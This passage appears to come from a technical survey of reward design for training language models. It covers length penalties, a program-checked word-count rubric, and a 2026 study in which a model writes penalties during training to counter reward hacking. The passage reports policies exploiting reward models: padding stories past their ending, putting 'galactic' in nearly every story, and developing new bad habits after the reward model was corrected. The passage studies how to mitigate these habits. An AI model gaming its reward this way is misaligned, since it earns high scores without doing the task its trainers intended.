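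Each length penalty is capped at 5 points, more than the 4 points between a win and a loss. A greeting that wins its comparison but is far too long therefore gets −3, less than the −2 of a losing greeting within the limit. When all six texts in a group are over the limit, the penalty still favours the shorter ones until it reaches the cap. A penalty based on the group's average length would also favour shorter texts, but it would do so even below the limit, where this penalty doesn't apply. Once all six texts reach the cap, each loses 5 points, and subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty.

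Long-form tasks have no maximum length apart from the 4,000-token limit on every response. The trainer also removes any written plan before the judge compares two texts and before measuring their length, so the length penalties don't stop plans from growing. In training, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses became much shorter, while the 8-billion-parameter model's stayed longer, at about 1,850 tokens on average. Those averages mix short and long tasks, so they don't show how well either limit worked.

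*Open Rubric System* likewise handles length outside the comparison. If a prompt specifies a word count, a program checks it, and a violation can either lower the reward or disqualify the text. This prevents padding only when the prompt implies a limit that a program can check.

### Penalties written during training

A trainer may not know in advance which penalties the policy will need. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) let a language model write them during training. They use a scalar reward model and subtract the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Every five steps, the language model reads 32 recent responses, each marked as above or below its group's average, and looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time. A judge then checks every new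 response against the current list, and each violation lowers the response's score by 0.5 points.

In creative writing, the list soon included a penalty for excessive length. The version from step 25 described stories of well over 2,000 words with needless scenes and epilogues. It also described lower-scoring responses in the same group as more focused, which the judge can't check because it sees only one response at a time. A revised version from step 45 dropped the comparison and described stories of 2,500 words or more that continue past their natural ending. The language model didn't discover this problem entirely on its own, because its instructions list length inflation among the typical problems to look for.

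If all 16 stories in a group are too long, the group mean cancels this penalty too. The penalty works only while the policy writes some stories that avoid it, so introducing the penalty early helps. A penalty that increased with every extra word would work for longer.

After 200 steps, the policy trained on the reward model alone scored 54.8 out of 100 on a creative-writing benchmark, down from a peak of 58.9. Almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the penalties, the final score was 60.5 and the peak was 62.1. Over the whole run, 15 different penalties entered the list, so these scores don't show that the length penalties caused the gain. But the result suggests that a scalar reward model and an ordinary group baseline can support longer training if something else penalizes the policy's bad habits.

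In a separate experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 preference pairs in which the rejected response showed one of the discovered bad habits, then trained a new policy on the corrected model. The policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the bad habits that emerged were different from the earlier ones.
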